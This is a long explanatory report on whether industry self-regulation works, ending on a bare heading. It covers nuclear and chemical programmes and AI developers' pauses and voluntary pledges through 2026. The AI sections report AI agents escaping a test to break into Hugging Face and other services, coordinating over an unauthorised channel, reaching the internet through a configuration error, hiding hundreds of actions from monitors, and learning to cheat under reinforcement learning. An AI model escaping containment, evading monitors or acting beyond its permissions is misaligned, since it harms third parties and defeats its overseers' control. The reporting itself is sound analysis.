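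Davis-Besse is the strongest evidence against INPO. In 2002 workers at the plant discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. Greenpeace cites this near miss, along with INPO's lack of public transparency, as a reason not to copy the model. The NRC had also let the plant postpone the inspection that would have found the hole. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, accuses the NRC more generally of leaving serious safety problems open for nearly 20 years. If so, INPO may deserve more of the credit for any improvement, but the regulator behind it was less reliable than the Peach Bottom case suggests.

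### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It was the worst of several events that damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

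The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, partly to improve safety and partly to improve its public image. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, accidents and talking to neighbours.

The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

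King and Lenox tested whether membership in the programme made a difference, using the reports that American factories must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 companies were members at any one time, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Adding up pounds of chemicals would treat arsenic like rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and compared each plant with that figure:

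relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

King and Lenox scored each plant by subtracting its expected releases from its actual releases. A plant expected to release 100 units that released 150 would score 50. If it released 120 the next year and was still expected to release 100, its score would fall to 20, an improvement of 30. They put the scores on a common scale and averaged them for each company. Under this method, a company doesn't score worse just for being large or for making products that are dirty to produce.

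Companies in Responsible Care were more likely to be large and well known, and they polluted more than other companies of their size and type. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant effect. This test is weak because it could detect an effect only through companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, but it is still a good reason not to claim that Responsible Care made its members worse. It is safer to conclude that it didn't make them clean up faster.

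Chemical companies as a whole cut their toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, with faster cuts after 1990. Most of that acceleration came from companies outside the Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have helped by drawing attention to the companies that stayed out. This is possible, but a law that covered both groups explains the acceleration at least as well.

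Congress had passed that law in 1986, after Bhopal and a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. It requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, but not to release less. Factories that fail to report can face a heavy fine. The government publishes the figures, so neighbours, journalists and investors can compare companies. In 1988, shortly before the first reports were due, the head of Monsanto promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. The economist James Hamilton found that when the government released the first data in June 1989, companies that appeared in it lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value.

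These facts are only suggestive, because the disclosure law covered nearly the whole industry at once, leaving no similar group of companies to compare. Some of the reductions may also have come from changes in how companies measured their releases. Even so, the law put pressure on individual companies, whereas Responsible Care let good and bad performers use the same badge. King and Lenox needed the figures that the law made public to do their study.

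King and Lenox also offer a convincing explanation for the programme's weakness. Fishermen who agree to catch fewer fish are protecting something they all need, so they suffer if the agreement fails. Chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which suffers only when other people learn about the pollution. A trade association can therefore help its members by changing what the public thinks, even if they pollute as much as before. Of the three programmes, Responsible Care was most clearly a response to public opinion, which may be part of the reason it did so little to reduce pollution.

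The programme also aimed to prevent accidents. In later studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released more pollution than comparable plants but had far fewer accidents. Companies had a much stronger reason to follow good advice on preventing explosions than on cutting pollution, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and can kill their own staff.

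By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme that third parties verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article on King's work, cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping to improve the programme. The industry had promised in 1989 to listen to the public, but published evidence of failure seems to be part of why it accepted outside checks.

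### When self-regulation changed what people did

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Scientists with federal grants | In practice, every nuclear utility | Members of the trade association |
| Who checked | University committees and NIH | INPO staff and people from other plants | Each company itself, at first |
| What a violator could lose | Grants | Affordable insurance, executives' jobs and, through the NRC, permission to operate | Membership, in theory |
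| What changed | Scientists postponed experiments and adopted containment | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, alongside stricter regulation | No faster fall in pollution than at other companies, but fewer accidents |

Biologists and nuclear operators depended on something an outsider could take away, and someone else checked their work. Neither was true of the chemical companies in the 1990s. King looked at a wider range of programmes and similarly concludes that the ones that work usually have a government or an activist group that can punish members, an impartial check on compliance, and a way to revise the rules. NIH revised its guidelines to make them less strict, which helped keep scientists willing to follow them.

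Scientists and industries also had more reason to act on their own when they would bear the harm themselves. A reactor accident would have hurt every utility, and careless work with bacteria would have endangered the scientists first. Neighbours bore most of the harm from chemical pollution, so a company had much less reason to prevent it unless the neighbours could find out about it.

It also helped that nuclear utilities hardly competed. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by regulators, so a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to run a safer plant. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete for the same customers and staff, so they would probably be less willing to tell one another what went wrong.

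Safety standards can weaken when the body that writes them also lobbies for the industry. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the American Petroleum Institute did both for the oil industry. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's safety standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. The federal government had adopted many of these standards as regulations, so the law was weaker too. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

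INPO had nearly all of these conditions at once, so we can't tell from its record which of them is essential. A better test would follow many organisations that made the same promise under different amounts of official scrutiny.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. From 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. The agency would drop 75% of the punitive part of a fine, or all of it if the company had a system for finding violations. A plant that used this offer in effect promised to police itself, and they examined whether it complied better afterwards.

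Plants were more likely to keep the promise when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to keep it if they made it under an explicit threat of punishment. The two findings are compatible because regular inspections also assure a manager who wants to obey the law that rivals can't cheat, while a threat aimed at one plant may produce a promise made only to end the threat. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

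They also found that plants with a poor record were much less likely to follow through. This is a serious problem for voluntary programmes, because companies with a poor record may be especially keen to join, as the dirtier chemical companies were. A programme can then include most of the companies that worry the public and still have little effect on their behaviour.

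## What have AI developers changed under pressure?

AI developers have changed course under pressure several times since 2018. The pressure usually came from people who could hurt a specific company, such as its own engineers or a bereaved parent who could sue. The largest changes in 2026 came after the developers' own models carried out break-ins. There is less evidence that general public concern about AI caused these changes.

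### Google's engineers and the drone contract

In September 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen later resigned over it. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Within a week Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

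The order of events suggests that employees' objections caused Google to withdraw from the contract. Leaked emails show that executives had expected a bad public reaction much earlier but went ahead with the deal. In 2017 Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, urged colleagues not to mention AI when they announced it, because military AI was "red meat to the media". Concern about the public affected how Google planned to describe the contract, but Google gave it up only after employees objected.

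Greene put the contract's value at $9 million, which is tiny for Google, but emails obtained by The Intercept suggest the company hoped to earn as much as $250 million a year. Amazon and Microsoft faced the same public opinion and continued to work for the Pentagon. In 2019, Microsoft employees also protested against a contract to supply the army with headsets. Far fewer people signed their letter than had signed the one at Google, and Microsoft kept the contract.

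In February 2025 Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted less than seven years and which nobody outside the company could enforce. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had by then opened their models to American defence work, so Google was refusing business that its rivals accepted. Google's employees also had less power than in 2018. In 2024 the company had dismissed dozens of them after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

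### Facial recognition and the police

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against racist policing spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon barred police from using its face-matching software, Rekognition, for a year. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until a national law regulated it.

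The timing is unusually informative because the case against the technology was not new. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Civil liberties groups, some shareholders and some Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling the technology to police, and for two years it refused. By June 2020 the public mood had changed, while the evidence and the employees' demands were much the same.

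However, people were mainly angry at the police, so the episode is good evidence that public anger can change what an AI company does, but weaker evidence that concern about AI itself can. The halts also cost the companies little. Microsoft said it wasn't selling the software to American police at the time, and facial recognition was a small business for IBM and Amazon. Clearview AI, which depended much more on police customers, kept selling.

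Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021, but the halt covers only face matching by police in criminal investigations. In early 2024 a Justice Department list showed that the FBI had started a project using Amazon's Rekognition. IBM agreed in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British Home Office that includes facial matching, but said this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up. Microsoft went further in 2024 and barred American police from using its OpenAI-based service for facial recognition. Congress still hasn't passed the law Microsoft said it was waiting for.

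### The pause of 2023 that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. A YouGov poll that spring found that most Americans supported such a pause.

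In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No laboratory observed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its existing schedule. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Google released Gemini in December. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded an AI company, xAI, the same month the letter appeared, and it released its first model in November.

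Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, though Amodei had an interest in the conclusion because his own company would have had to stop. A pause could also have given governments time to write rules, even if researchers learned little from it.

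The 2023 letter failed even though the public was already worried and many famous people had signed it. Unlike in 2026, no model had attacked another company, and few employees of the leading laboratories were asking for a slowdown.

### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The same month, Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

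Meta's response is the easiest to attribute, because the company confirmed that it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. In September the FTC demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children. Character.AI announced in October that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

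Minors made up less than 10% of Character.AI's users, so the company kept most of its business. It also faced several lawsuits, which it and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. xAI did not face a comparable lawsuit over a child's death, and it launched a flirtatious companion in July 2025. The contrast suggests that lawsuits and press reports about a named company mattered more than general unease about chatbots. The public probably mattered indirectly, because a bereaved parent's testimony makes it risky for legislators or regulators to do nothing.

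California passed a law in October 2025 that requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and extra protections for minors. The law also lets injured people sue.

### From the Hugging Face breach to Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models: about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack.

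The months that followed brought more pauses than the industry had ever announced.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; OpenAI stops the research runs most likely to allow another escape | Work resumed in stages |
| By mid-August | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Congress has not acted on it |
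| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Both ended by 28 August |
| August | Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Most of it resumed by 1 September |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay; Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise to admit outside evaluators | METR has worked inside Anthropic since October |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model reaches the internet without permission; OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |
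| Late September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release reported by late November |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model and paused general release of new frontier models | Both continue; training due to start in January |

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on models it meant to release. Models trained this way can learn to cheat, and both OpenAI and Anthropic partly blamed their reinforcement learning for what their agents had done.

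The timing supports this account. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It tightened the rules for Astra after concluding on 7 August that the model might be critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

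OpenAI also reports that the changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Its largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September.

Pressure from employees is the main rival explanation for the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter in which staff asked the American government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the letter was a response to the rogue agents, and OpenAI had taken its first steps as soon as the breach came to light. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, yet by 2 September only OpenAI and Anthropic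 had disclosed a pause in training.

The letter also differed from the Project Maven protest, in which employees opposed their own management. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. It asked for a common mechanism, which would have slowed their competitors as well.

Staff may have had more influence by leaving. In *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the safety non-profit Fathom, said that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, among others. The risk of losing more staff could explain why OpenAI paused for longer than it needed to repair the immediate fault, but nobody outside the company can tell how long that repair would have taken.

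Anthropic's pause in training shows how little outsiders could see. On 14 August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause had therefore probably begun before 14 August, although the two statements may refer to different models.

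Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), an outside firm had set up the test wrongly and left it connected to the internet. These incidents are the most likely trigger for the pause, but they don't explain everything Anthropic did, because it had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the breach at Hugging Face.

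Public concern explains little about the timing in August, because fear that AI could threaten humankind had hardly changed in a year. Concern may still have made another accident look more expensive, especially because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their internal records might show this, but their published statements don't.

### Amodei's essay and the evaluators in the office

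On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, arguing that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that frontier developers admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common limits, and that governments seek an international arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The outside evaluators, called "embedded evaluators", would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

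The timing fits public concern better here than it did in August. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about extinction, had resigned a few days earlier. The blogger Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon's resignation had brought worries about safety into the mainstream, so Amodei could expect a good reception. That may explain why Amodei published when he did, but it explains less about the content, which closely follows what had gone wrong in the summer.

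Fear of federal regulators seems a poor explanation. President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after the essay appeared, and Amodei was asking governments to require the same access at other companies. A company may want rules that also bind its rivals, as DuPont did with CFCs, but then it is seeking regulation rather than avoiding it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that he acted before any law because legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly.

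Some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale, and the company did gain attention. But it also accepted more outside scrutiny than a company interested only in publicity probably would have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

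The terms resulted from bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and one person close to the talks said that Anthropic then became more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose its own evaluators. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

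Competition is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's matching promise, since refusing would likely have made the company look less careful than its main competitor. Altman endorsed the idea soon after Amodei's essay and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But he also said OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks, so he may have agreed with Amodei anyway.

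### Another escape and a shelved release

OpenAI's next pause came directly after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired what they had found and resumed training on 1 October.

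The public learned this only on 23 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

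During the pause, OpenAI also gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests and that the decision came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference. This was probably OpenAI's clearest commercial sacrifice that year, because the company lost a major product launch when it would have drawn the most attention.

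The test results best explain why OpenAI held the model back. Public concern was high that week, but it had been about as high in early September, when OpenAI released Astra itself. Concern might have raised the standard that a new model had to meet, but showing this would require evidence that OpenAI would have released a model with the same results in a year with less public concern.

### A delay without an incident

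Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei (2026) wrote on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anyone who steals the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the delay.

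Public pressure might therefore seem a more likely cause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

These events cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in the document it filed for investors on 26 October, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical blog Tech Trenches. That document mentioned only protection against theft. The weights are among the company's most valuable property, so it had a strong commercial reason to guard them even without protests. The criticism in November may still have influenced how prominently Amodei announced the delay.

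Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule. It concedes that a false statement to investors carries legal risk, which makes an invented delay unlikely.

How much the company gave up is less clear. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, which suggests investors didn't mind, but MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy.

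Anthropic also kept releasing models during the autumn. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Freedom Bunker, a weak source that mostly republishes other sites, also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. If the report is right, his support did little to slow Google, and Anthropic was giving up time to a competitor that kept releasing models.

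On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could monitor their models better. He suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But laboratories use different data, which makes their scores harder to compare, and a model can become more capable after pre-training without any change in the perplexity measured during pre-training. The proposal also did not say what developers must achieve before passing the limit or who would check (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). Altman supported it, but no other company had agreed to it.

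Every pause that ended in 2026 ended when the developer that had called it was satisfied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that pacing needed to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

### Did alarm about AI also speed it up?

Some critics think that alarm about AI has done more to accelerate the technology than to restrain it. In a May 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because of concerns about safety.

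Altman made a similar point in 2023. He wrote that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI. Yudkowsky's warnings had drawn future founders to the subject and helped DeepMind find investors.

This claim is about a small number of worried people rather than public concern, since few people had thought about AI risk in 2015. It still matters to campaigners, because a warning can persuade some listeners to build AI sooner and more carefully.

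In his second essay, Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI. He says a careful leading company can publish its safety methods, attract talented staff and push others to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

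The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. If, as he believes, even the best safety practices are inadequate, the safety gains don't make up for the race to more powerful AI. He also notes that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place. This seems the strongest point against Amodei, because it suggests that Anthropic could keep much of its influence while doing less to drive the race. Amodei answers that a company has less influence when it is behind.

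Anthropic's history gives some support to both sides. It had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but chose not to release it. Months later, OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a rush among technology companies. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading AI companies, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. According to Nolan, some of them argue it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

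OpenAI and Anthropic very probably made powerful AI arrive sooner, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Other companies would have built similar systems eventually, since Google already owned DeepMind in 2015 and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. The few months that now separate the leading American developers are a poor measure of the effect, because each spends more and works faster with the others close behind.

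Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. This makes Amodei's theory easier to test. If Anthropic's example influences other developers as much as he thinks, OpenAI and Google will probably adopt a similar waiting period before any law requires one.

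## Do AI companies keep the promises they make when concern is high?

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary commitment, so the company can shorten it or drop it without asking anyone. AI developers have made many such promises since 2023, often while voters and governments were alarmed. By the end of 2024, the companies that had signed a set of White House commitments could show they had kept about half of them. The leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop work on a model that became too dangerous.

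### What companies told the White House in 2023

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's White House in July 2023, four months after the open letter that asked for a pause. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The signatories promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The remaining promises were to publish what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they would keep these promises until laws covered the same subjects, but the White House set up no way of checking whether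 they did.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their original wording. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company protects the weights with suitable cybersecurity, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to have "advanced privacy".

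A "yes" required evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and news reports did not count. A "no" could therefore mean that a company had broken its promise, or that it had kept the promise but published no evidence of it. The companies had not agreed to publish such evidence, except under the promise on public reporting.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

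Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. It is reasonable for companies to withhold some details, because a detailed description of their security could help a thief. But for each of the three questions, at least one company published evidence, so the others could probably have said more.

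In other respects the 53% is generous. Companies with no image or audio models automatically passed the questions about labelling such material. Every company passed the question about reporting what its models can do, which companies have to do anyway to sell them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations. When it was scored, Reuters had not yet exposed the company's guidelines on romantic chats with children.

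It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the early signatories already did in their ordinary business. If so, high scores mostly reflect what companies would have done anyway. The researchers recommend that companies report what they have done to keep a promise, perhaps six months after making it, which would help show what they had changed.

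### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Each framework was supposed to set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds.

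Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, within days of the deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced them. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months. The final version took six months, and xAI released its Grok 4 model in the meantime. Mistral, a French developer, and the Chinese company now called Z.ai signed at Seoul but still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

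*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside review from 2025, assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The companies' failure to reach 52% is harder to excuse, because a company could have earned that score by copying the best practices already written into the twelve frameworks.

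Even when a company has published a framework, it can be hard to tell whether it has kept its promises. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short first account of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was honouring them. The Seoul promises included public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on each model, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

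### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. One area, existential safety, covers a company's plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI.

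| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

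The institute campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, and it chose both the questions and the panel. It also acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential safety, the area that lowers every company's score. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral considers the method unsuitable for companies that let people download their models. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the panel had less evidence to credit.

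For these reasons, the companies' ranking is probably more informative than their letter grades. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is less significant than it seems, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The panel's comments on particular practices are more useful. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outsiders tested a model relative to its own use of it. It said outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. About a month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. That test was different from everyday use by staff, but it also took place before the public could use the models, a period outsiders had hardly examined.

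The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. All four companies had promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. They can still claim to be keeping that promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and can move them.

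Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks in the same period. The institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so the improvement is only weak evidence that voluntary promises were working.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

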